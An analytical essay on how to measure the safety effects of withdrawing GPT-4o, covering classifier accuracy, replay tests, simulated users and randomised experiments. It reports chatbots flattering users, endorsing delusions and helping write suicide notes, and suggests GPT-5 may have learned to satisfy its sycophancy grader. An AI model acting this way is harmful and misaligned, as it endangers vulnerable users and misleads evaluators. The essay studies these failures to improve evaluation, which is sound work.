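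The formula works this well only because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the analysts assumed a specificity of 99.85% instead of 99.9%, they would calculate an initial prevalence of about 0.007%, a tenth of the true figure. Assuming 99.95% would give 0.13%, almost twice the true figure, and assuming 99.8% would give a negative number. Reviewers would have to read nearly 400,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations to estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points.

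Reading the flagged conversations is far more efficient. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 1,559 flagged conversations and find that 36% are harmful, the analysts can multiply the flagged rate by this precision to estimate that the classifier detected harm in 0.056% of all conversations. This omits the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which make up another 0.014%. These are hard to count because reviewers would find only one or two among 10,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily from conversations that the classifier almost flagged, as long as the analysts weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

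When researchers count users instead of conversations, the number of false positives also depends on how much each person uses the chatbot. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations, and researchers count every user with at least one flag in a week. They will wrongly count about 0.10% of people who have 10 conversations a week, and about 0.15% if those people start having 15. Heavier use can therefore raise the measured rate even if nobody's conversations become more harmful, and this can hide an improvement.

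### Severity ratings in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published much more about the accuracy of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

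Three of the scales cover what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs about reality, replaces their moral judgements or takes over important decisions. The other four cover the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority.

On the reality scale, a mild case might be a chatbot that flatters the user or fails to correct a wrong statistic. In a moderate case, the chatbot validates questionable beliefs, and in a severe one, it confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information. Role-play does not count if the user knows it is role-play. On the vulnerability scale, moderate means significant vulnerability, for example from acute distress or a major upheaval, and severe includes acute crises and imminent threats to safety. A severe reality rating therefore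 comes close to indicating a harmful conversation, while a severe vulnerability rating is closer to a measure of user distress.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. The first figure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead someone, so it is not comparable to OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07%, which is the share of ChatGPT users who show symptoms of psychosis or mania.

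The rates also varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A change in the mix of subjects can therefore change Claude's overall rate.

Sampling error in this study is small. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%, assuming every label is right.

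To check the labels, a person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, producing 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less reassuring for a study of severe cases, because a severe conversation rated moderate would still count as within one level. Sharma and colleagues drew the sample entirely from chats on which users had left feedback, and deliberately included many that an initial classifier had rated severe. Such a sample helps check whether the model can apply the scales, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a false-flag rate of a few in 10,000.

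The low rate itself offers some reassurance. If only 0.076% of all conversations were rated severe for reality distortion, at most 0.076% were wrongly rated severe, so the whole process has a specificity of at least 99.92%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about their classifiers for actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief, which they validated on only a handful of examples. They reason that a classifier prone to false alarms would have wrongly flagged many conversations. A low detection rate rules out a high false-flag rate but not low precision. Signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and if the false-flag rate were 0.03%, more than half of those detections would be mistakes.

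Sharma and colleagues tested the screener separately on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. It removed 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it removed the same share of such conversations from the main sample, the published rates would be about 12% too low, before accounting for false flags. But that share may differ, because the screener removed 78% of all conversations in the feedback sample and 93% in the main one. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

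A classifier error that stays constant matters less for judging a withdrawal than for estimating the true level of harm. If the classifier misses the same share of harmful conversations before and after the withdrawal, the percentage change in the true cases it detects is still correct. But its errors may change when the model does, which could bias the comparison.

### How a new model disturbs the count

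A company may update its classifier or taxonomy at the same time as its chatbot, because the same concerns often prompt both changes. In the invented example, suppose the true prevalence stays at 0.07% but a better classifier raises specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%. False flags halve, and total flags fall from 1,559 to 1,060 per million conversations. This 32% drop is larger than the 18% drop the old classifier would have shown if the true prevalence had halved.

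A shared taxonomy can cause problems even if it never changes. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach models how to respond and to track their performance. A new model may therefore get better at satisfying the written rules than at helping people, and a classifier based on those rules would miss the difference. Reviewers who did not write the taxonomy could test for this by judging the replies without it.

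The new model's style can also change how well an unchanged classifier works. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to treat words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" as possible signs of misplaced confidence, and to rate hedged agreement as less severe than explicit confirmation. That is reasonable, because a confident endorsement of a delusion is usually worse. But if a new model cautiously endorses the same delusion over many messages, the classifier may miss a harmful conversation that it would have caught in the old model's more emphatic prose.

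Suppose its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% for this reason while true prevalence stays at 0.07%. The number of flags falls by only 9%, from 1,559 to 1,419. If the analysts then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity, they will calculate a prevalence of 0.0525%. They will report a 25% improvement when there was none, so a correction based on outdated error rates can be more misleading than the raw count.

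Tone is a plausible source of such errors. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four language models with human experts across 70,000 ratings of mental health replies. The models gave systematically higher scores than the experts. They were reliable on qualities such as guidance and informativeness but less precise on empathy and partly unreliable on safety. Inflating every chatbot's scores equally would have little effect on a comparison. But GPT-4o and its successors differed in how warm they sounded, so a judge that inflated scores more for warm replies would favour the warmer chatbot.

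Changes in what users disclose can also distort the count, and the effect depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's figure for suicidal users includes only explicit signs, so it omits a person who once stated their intentions plainly but now only hints at them. The share of messages about suicide could rise instead, because a model that asks careful follow-up questions may receive six such messages from someone who would have written two to its predecessor. The number of messages would then triple with no change in the number of suicidal users, possibly because the new model is responding better.

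### Scoring both periods the same way

A company can address most of these problems by saving random samples of conversations from before and after the change, drawn from the same kinds of accounts, and labeling both with one frozen classifier. A frozen classifier keeps the same model, instructions, taxonomy and threshold for a flag. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they applied the same classifiers and prompts to more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. They had to use feedback data because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. A company that plans to withdraw a model therefore has to set aside its sample beforehand. If the classifier is a language model, the company must also keep that version running.

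Freezing the classifier removes the effect of updates, but the two models' different styles can still affect its labels. To correct for this, people need to label conversations from both periods afresh. Old labels are a poor substitute because reviewers' standards may have shifted since then. The reviewers should receive conversations from the two periods in mixed order, without dates or model names. They may still recognise GPT-4o from its prose, so if they are only counting distress, they could see just the users' messages. To judge whether a conversation was harmful, they have to read the replies as well.

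In the example where harm halves, reviewers checking 1,000 random flags from each period would expect to confirm about 359 from before the withdrawal and 219 from after it. Multiplying each period's precision by its flagged rate gives detected prevalences of 0.056% before and 0.028% after. With a million conversations in each sample, the estimated fall of 50% has a 95% interval of about 41% to 57%. The number of flags alone would show a much smaller fall.

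This estimate assumes that the classifier misses the same share of harmful conversations in both periods. The reviewers can test this by also reading unflagged conversations, especially those that scored just below the threshold. If they find more missed cases among the new model's conversations, part of the apparent improvement comes from the classifier.

Labeling every conversation correctly would not remove differences in what people disclose to each model. When the AI evaluator Transluce explained in August 2026 why it used simulated users, it noted that no two real users have the same conversation twice. A lower rate of bad replies in live traffic can therefore come from a better model or from easier conversations.

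## Replay tests and simulated users

A replay test sends the same user messages to the old and new models and compares their replies, so a difference can't be due to one model getting easier conversations. Testers don't have to wait for rare cases to appear in live traffic, and they don't expose anyone in crisis to a model that may fail them.

Researchers supply the user's side in three ways. In single-reply replay, the model receives a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes only the next reply. In a scripted conversation, the model answers prewritten messages one by one. Its replies stay in the conversation but don't change the user's next message. A simulated user is a second language model that plays a person and reacts to each reply. Simulation is the most lifelike method, but researchers lose some control because two models that start with the same simulated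 person may be answering quite different messages ten turns later.

### OpenAI's tests on fixed messages

Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI gave several models a fixed set of messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and could elicit a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy. Its fast successor, gpt-5-main, scored 64% lower, at 0.052, and the GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.145 may not mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward. If the test scored replies in a similar way, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, although an early trial with live users also suggested that it was less sycophantic.

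In tests of other banned content, the new model, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual exploitation failures minor.

In October 2025, clinicians rated replies for OpenAI from GPT-4o and the newly updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The three comparisons used 677, 630 and 507 replies, so the percentages are imprecise. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and the clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, the 39% reduction would have a 95% interval of about 23% to 51%.

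OpenAI's most striking figures compare two versions of GPT-5 and do not involve GPT-4o. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged that 27% of the August version's replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 92% of the October version's. Compliance rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

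Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of mishandling each of 1,000 difficult messages, and a tester keeps only the roughly 200 it got wrong. If the same model answers those 200 again, it will mishandle about 40, so its failures will seem to have fallen by 80% even though the model hasn't changed. Collecting fresh replies from the old model removes this error, and OpenAI ran the August version on the new tests afterwards. But the tests would still concentrate on the older models' weaknesses and could miss new weaknesses.

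Estimates from live traffic suggest that the tests overstated some of the gains. The share of failing replies in the mental health test fell by 90%, from 73% to 7%, whereas OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the fall was about 95% in the test and about 80% in live traffic. The results were closer for suicide and self-harm, with a fall of 61% in the test and 65% in live traffic.

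### Replaying the conversations of people who were harmed

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, that showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love for the user. At each of the user's messages, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the reply. The researchers did not add the reply to the conversation, so the next test also used the original transcript.

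| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or otherwise relational | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its replies were far better than those in the transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had deliberately picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly. Delusional replies were 82% lower with GPT-5.4 than in the transcripts, but 69% lower than with GPT-4o under the same conditions, which is still a large fall.

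Besides selection, differences in setup may explain some of the gap between the transcripts and the rerun. The original users talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which included OpenAI's standing instructions and possibly a memory of earlier chats, and may have used a different version of the model. If any of these differences made GPT-4o more likely to reinforce delusions, the rerun understates how much it did so in ChatGPT.

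In the replays, models did not improve steadily from one to the next. GPT-4 Turbo, which preceded GPT-4o, gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI retired on the same day as GPT-4o, was about as bad as GPT-4o. When GPT-4o's last users were moved to a new model in February 2026, ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, not GPT-5.4.

Some of those users may have switched to another company's chatbot. In tests on the same conversations, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20, with reasoning turned off, gave delusional replies about 70% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Switching to these models could therefore cancel the benefit of a withdrawal for the people most at risk.

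The test covers 12,591 messages from only 18 people, who each contributed between 3 and 99 stretches. Leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between older and newer models. The judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Short stretches may make models look safer than they are in very long chats. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

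### Scripts and the question of empathy

Many people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement complained that the newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist, each with ten user messages. The scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. The researchers ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales.

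Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that chance could easily produce. Crisis recognition improved from 8.41 to 9.20, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The overall score across all six scales barely changed because the shifts partly cancelled out.

The models also differ widely at particular moments, which the averages don't show. In a script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini could therefore help a teenager who hints at self-harm but leave an adult who panics with worse advice.

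The empathy result is statistically fairly precise. If the 70 conversations per model are independent, the data are compatible with GPT-5-mini scoring anywhere from 0.13 points lower than GPT-4o to 0.33 points higher. But the judge was a language model, and *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* found such judges imprecise on empathy. Users may also have been missing a quality the scale does not capture. The test also compared the wrong pair of models for judging the withdrawal, because Keeman and Keeman used GPT-5-mini through the API, and OpenAI's system card lists the small GPT-5 model offered there as the successor to o4-mini, not GPT-4o.

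### Users played by another model

In August 2026, Transluce published the largest test with simulated users. It covers 77 model variants, some of them different configurations of the same model, that eight companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases. It generated more than 50,000 conversations, and automated judges checked them for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

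Transluce took more care than most to make its simulated users realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make the simulated users write more like real people.

Transluce found that GPT-4o and its contemporaries Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. It also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models more often helped users reach other people.

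Recent models still did badly when a user presented their situation as a practical task. They helped with fiction about suicide even when details suggested it was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. Axios reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, for example when a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the text they asked for. Such a reply would pass a test that checks only for a crisis line but fail one that checks for the farewell note. Older models more often gave the harmful material without expressing concern, so the two tests could give different estimates of how much a replacement had improved.

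A simulated user also lacks a body and a life outside the chat. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated user who agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still chatting. GPT-5 replied approvingly throughout. A real person would probably have stopped writing, so GPT-5 would not have produced the later replies.

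### The same model in ChatGPT and through the API

Nearly all these tests use the API because software can run thousands of conversations through it. But people use ChatGPT, which may add instructions, filters, memory and routing. To find out whether this matters, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening prompts, about conspiracies, psychosis, mania and pseudoscience, on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played the user for 20 turns. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied Kimi's messages into the website by hand. Two research assistants then graded how often and how strongly good and bad behaviours appeared in the 56 conversations, which contained 1,120 replies.

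In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, which included sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, escalating drama and giving harmful advice. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API as it did in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller.

An API test exaggerates the gap between the models, because GPT-4o scored worse through the API than in ChatGPT and GPT-5 scored better. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's score was about three times GPT-5's. Through the API, GPT-4o scored nearly six times GPT-5's ChatGPT score, and GPT-5 scored below its own ChatGPT score, so GPT-4o would look about six times as bad as GPT-5, or more. These ratios are rough because there were only 14 conversations per condition and agreement between the graders was moderate.

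The largest difference was in referrals to outside help, which GPT-4o made 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Routing to GPT-5 may have contributed, since OpenAI was already testing it in late September 2025 and Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October. If they ran the ChatGPT conversations at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o. The comparison would then show what GPT-4o users experienced, which matters for measuring the effect of the withdrawal, but not how GPT-4o itself behaved.

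In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A test of a single reply could therefore favour GPT-4o at the fourth turn and GPT-5 near the end. GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn.

Transluce used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their chatbots with their APIs. It found that the models were not generally safer in the chatbots, apart from banners showing crisis resources. It could not check this for GPT-4o, which was no longer in ChatGPT, so its figures for the oldest models may overstate or understate what people experienced. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the figures are too high. But DelusionEval's rerun differed from the original transcripts, which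 raises the possibility that API tests make GPT-4o look safer than it was.

A model's behaviour can change while its API name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 with mid-August results on the same prompts from Spiral-Bench, a public test of sycophancy and delusion. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which may explain the reversal. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so comparing the two models in August could have led to a very different conclusion from comparing them eight weeks later.

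### The test that GPT-5 failed

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o. CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and judged 63 of GPT-5's replies (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) to be harmful. The journalist Landymore gives one example in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, in which GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to the user's parents and GPT-5 agreed.

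OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API instead of ChatGPT. It added that the study did not reflect the October update to GPT-5, the routing of sensitive conversations to safer models or the new parental controls.

The difference between the models is 11 replies. If the two sets of replies are independent samples, the 95% interval runs from 3 percentage points better for GPT-5 to 22 points worse, so chance could explain the difference. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise because both models received the same prompts. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports another CCDH finding, that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its replies and GPT-4o in 9%. Chance can't explain that difference. Whether that encouragement is harmful depends on the reply, since a follow-up question can keep a suicidal person talking or offer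 them more dangerous material.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement with the other tests. CCDH mostly asked for things that a chatbot should not provide, whereas the tests of sycophancy and delusion present a user who wants agreement, and the model fails by agreeing. OpenAI had changed how its models handle requests like CCDH's. GPT-4o was trained largely to comply or refuse, but GPT-5 was trained in "safe completion", giving as much help as OpenAI's safety policy allows. CCDH argued that this prevents less harm than refusal did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Quinn reported CCDH's complaint that GPT-5 often placed warnings right beside the dangerous content.

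Other studies partly support CCDH's finding. Transluce also found that newer models were too willing to help with writing about suicide, and Keeman and Keeman found that advice became less safe. A replacement that agrees less with delusions but refuses fewer dangerous requests would look better or worse depending on the mix of prompts, as in this invented example.

| Share of harmful replies | Old model | New model |
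|---|---|---|
| Prompts that express a delusion | 70% | 20% |
| Requests for dangerous material | 20% | 40% |
| **Test with 80% delusion prompts** | **60%** | **24%** |
| **Test with 20% delusion prompts** | **30%** | **36%** |

Both tests are accurate, but to tell which model is safer in use, we also need to know how often real users send each kind of message and how serious each failure is. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They scored ten models on 809 measures and found that the ranking also changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure.

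OpenAI's point about dates is reasonable for later versions. In its own tests, the October update raised the share of acceptable replies to requests for self-harm instructions from 80.5% to 89.0%. But ChatGPT had been running earlier versions of GPT-5 since August, so OpenAI can't use the update to rebut criticism of the replacement as users first experienced it.

The problem may persist in later models. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reported that the company Slingshot used CCDH's prompts to compare its own mental health chatbot, Ash, with several versions of ChatGPT. All did well on direct questions about suicide. On the subtler CCDH prompts, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time and Ash 6%. Slingshot has an obvious interest in that result, and its 42% is not strictly comparable with CCDH's 43% for GPT-4o because different people ran and judged the tests.

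There is some reason to doubt that ChatGPT's extra safeguards would have reversed the result CCDH got through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-4o behaved much better. If the same were true of CCDH's prompts, testing in ChatGPT would have made GPT-5 look even worse by comparison. But Kirgis and colleagues used prompts about delusions and conspiracies, so their findings may not apply to CCDH's prompts.

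### From bad replies to harmful conversations

A replay test isolates how a model behaves when it receives given messages. The number of harmful replies in real use also depends on how often people send such messages:

*harmful replies = sum over situations of (number of times users reach the situation × chance of a harmful reply there)*

Replay estimates only the second factor. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 conversations with an old model reach a point where the user states a delusion, and the model endorses it half the time, giving 5 harmful replies. A new model endorses it only 16% of the time, so a replay test shows a 68% fall, to 1.6. If the new model also calms conversations earlier, so that only 2 reach that point, the true number is 0.32, a fall of 94%. But if it is so engaging that 40 reach that point, the number rises to 6.4, which is higher than with the old model.

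This problem is especially serious when old transcripts are replayed. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations in which an earlier model had often been encouraging the delusion for many messages. GPT-5.4's own conversations might never have reached that point. A test with a simulated user can partly show whether they would, because the user responds to the new model's replies, but only within the length of the test and only if the simulated user reacts as a real person would.

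Real users also adapt to a model over days and weeks. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it, present it as fiction, start a new chat or try another chatbot, but a single-reply test ends at the refusal and counts it as a success. A user who finds the new model cold may stop confiding in it, which could help or harm them. Tests that fix the user's messages in advance cannot measure these reactions.

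Most tests also contain a far higher share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic does. In September 2026 OpenAI noted that most mental health tests had focused on emergencies and left other conversations poorly measured. Difficult cases make differences between models easier to detect, but the resulting percentages do not apply to live use. For example, multiplying Transluce's 69% to 82% by the number of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania would not give the number of people GPT-4o harmed. Researchers could reweight the results if they knew how common each situation was. Transluce's published dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude may help with this.

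Once OpenAI shuts down the last API snapshots of GPT-4o in January 2027, researchers will no longer be able to test how the model responds to new messages. They will still be able to grade the old replies by new criteria, because Transluce has published its 50,000 transcripts along with more than a million judgements of them.

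## Randomised experiments with live users

An experiment with live users can show how people react to a different model over days or weeks, which a replay test can't. The company decides at random who keeps the old model and who gets the new one, then compares the two groups over the same period.

### What random assignment removes

Suppose that 800,000 people use an old model, and a computer randomly assigns each of them, with equal odds, to keep it or lose it. Because the assignment doesn't depend on users' age, loneliness, subscription or what they talk about, the two groups of about 400,000 start out almost alike, even in ways the company has never measured.

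Both groups then use the chatbot during the same weeks, so if Valentine's Day or news of a lawsuit makes people write about suicide more often, it does so in both. Growth in the number of users doesn't affect the comparison, because people who join later belong to neither group. The groups start with the same mix of users, and if they later use the chatbot differently, the change of model caused that difference, so it counts as part of the effect. The people who kept the model therefore show what would have happened without the change. Chance can still make the groups differ, but analysts can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

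A company usually runs an A/B test before launching a new model. Most users stay on the old model while a small random share gets the new one. Keeping that share small limits the damage if the new model is bad, but the test normally ends when the company decides whether to launch.

In a holdback experiment, the company moves nearly everyone to the new model but keeps a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old one. This design suits effects that take months to appear. *SQR* (2018), a paper on balancing speed, quality and risk in online experiments, recommends long holdbacks only when the company has a clear question, because many run for a long time and end "without any learning".

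In a randomly staggered retirement, every user loses the model on a randomly assigned date. In the invented example below, a company retires a model for four equal groups of users, one group each week, and losing the model cuts the risk of a harmful conversation by a third.

| Week | Share of users without the old model | Weekly rate among them | Weekly rate among those who still have it |
|---|---|---|---|
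| Before | 0% | – | 1.2% |
| 1 (Valentine's Day) | 25% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.8% | – |

A before-and-after comparison of the first wave would show no change in week 1, since the rate is 1.2% both times. The users still on the old model show that the rate would otherwise have risen to 1.8%. By week 4 nobody has the old model, so a direct comparison is no longer possible.

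*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) points out that a company can randomise the timing of a rollout. Analysts then don't have to assume that the early and late groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) found that raising the treated share at a constant rate gives close to the most precise estimate.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for nearly all its remaining ChatGPT users on a single day in February 2026, so there was no randomised comparison between users who kept the model and users who lost it. The August 2025 rollout was gradual, but it allows such a comparison only if the order in which users were switched was random or close to it.

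### The A/B tests of GPT-5

The most direct randomised evidence on replacing GPT-4o is one sentence and a table row in the GPT-5 system card. In early A/B tests before the launch, OpenAI ran gpt-5-main, GPT-4o's fast successor, on live traffic and measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users. It fell by a similar amount, 64%, on OpenAI's fixed test messages.

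These results deserve more weight than the fixed-message score because real users were writing to both models and could react to the replies. They also cover free users, who permanently lost GPT-4o in August. Only a serious flaw in the grading could produce falls this large if there had been no improvement.

The precision of these figures is unknown because OpenAI, which called the measurement preliminary, did not publish the number of users or replies, the length of the tests, the starting rates, the margins of error or the grader's error rate. If it had graded 1,000 independent replies from each model in each group of users, and 10% of GPT-4o's were sycophantic, the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 79% for free users and from 62% to 84% for paid users. The gap between 69% and 75% could then easily be due to chance.

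Random assignment doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. Flagging harmless conversations would make the fall in harmful ones look smaller than it was, and mistaking a cooler tone for honesty would make it look larger.

The result also measures sycophancy per reply rather than per person, so the overall rate could fall sharply without helping the people most at risk. For example, sycophancy could disappear from millions of short exchanges about essays and emails but persist in the long nightly conversations of a few thousand people.

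Even a perfect measure of sycophantic replies would not show whether users were better off. Praising a weak poem is sycophantic but rarely harmful, and OpenAI did not report whether anyone in the tests became less deluded, less dependent or less suicidal. In the same document, it said that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. The tests also took place before OpenAI made GPT-5's personality warmer on 15 August, so the results describe a version that was the default for only eight days.

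### The update that passed its A/B tests

In April 2025, A/B tests helped persuade OpenAI to release its most notorious version of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and tested the best few on live users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

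The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway, citing positive signals from users. Its A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Neither these tests nor the others OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy in any detail.

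Nothing suggests that the randomisation failed. Users probably liked HH better and returned to it more often, but OpenAI needed to know whether it was good for them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much what users like can differ from what is good for them. In the study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

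An experiment judged by user engagement might have favoured keeping GPT-4o over GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley told staff the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It also proposed letting users volunteer to try models early in an "alpha" phase. Volunteers may notice problems that A/B results don't show, but they aren't a random sample, so data from them can't be used to estimate a rate for other users.

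### How many users an experiment needs

Sycophantic replies are common enough to measure in a modest sample. Harmful conversations are much rarer, and the number of users an experiment needs rises steeply as the outcome becomes rarer and the effect smaller. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

*users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

p₁ is the share of users affected with the old model, and p₂ is the share with the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally safe models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

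Suppose 0.15% of users are affected in a week and the new model lowers this by a tenth, to 0.135%. The first term is 2.8², or 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.002846, and the squared difference is 0.0000000225. The formula then gives about 990,000 users per group, or 2 million in all. If the new model halves the rate to 0.075%, the experiment needs only about 31,000 per group, because the difference is five times as large and the formula squares it.

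| Weekly rate with the old model | Users per group to detect a 10% fall | Users per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 98,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.15% | 990,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.015% | 9.9 million | 310,000 |

The middle row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which measures users' distress. The bottom row would apply if the chatbot mishandled these conversations for one in ten of those users. The top row would apply to a group with ten times the average risk. The people who stayed with GPT-4o may be such a group, but this is unproven.

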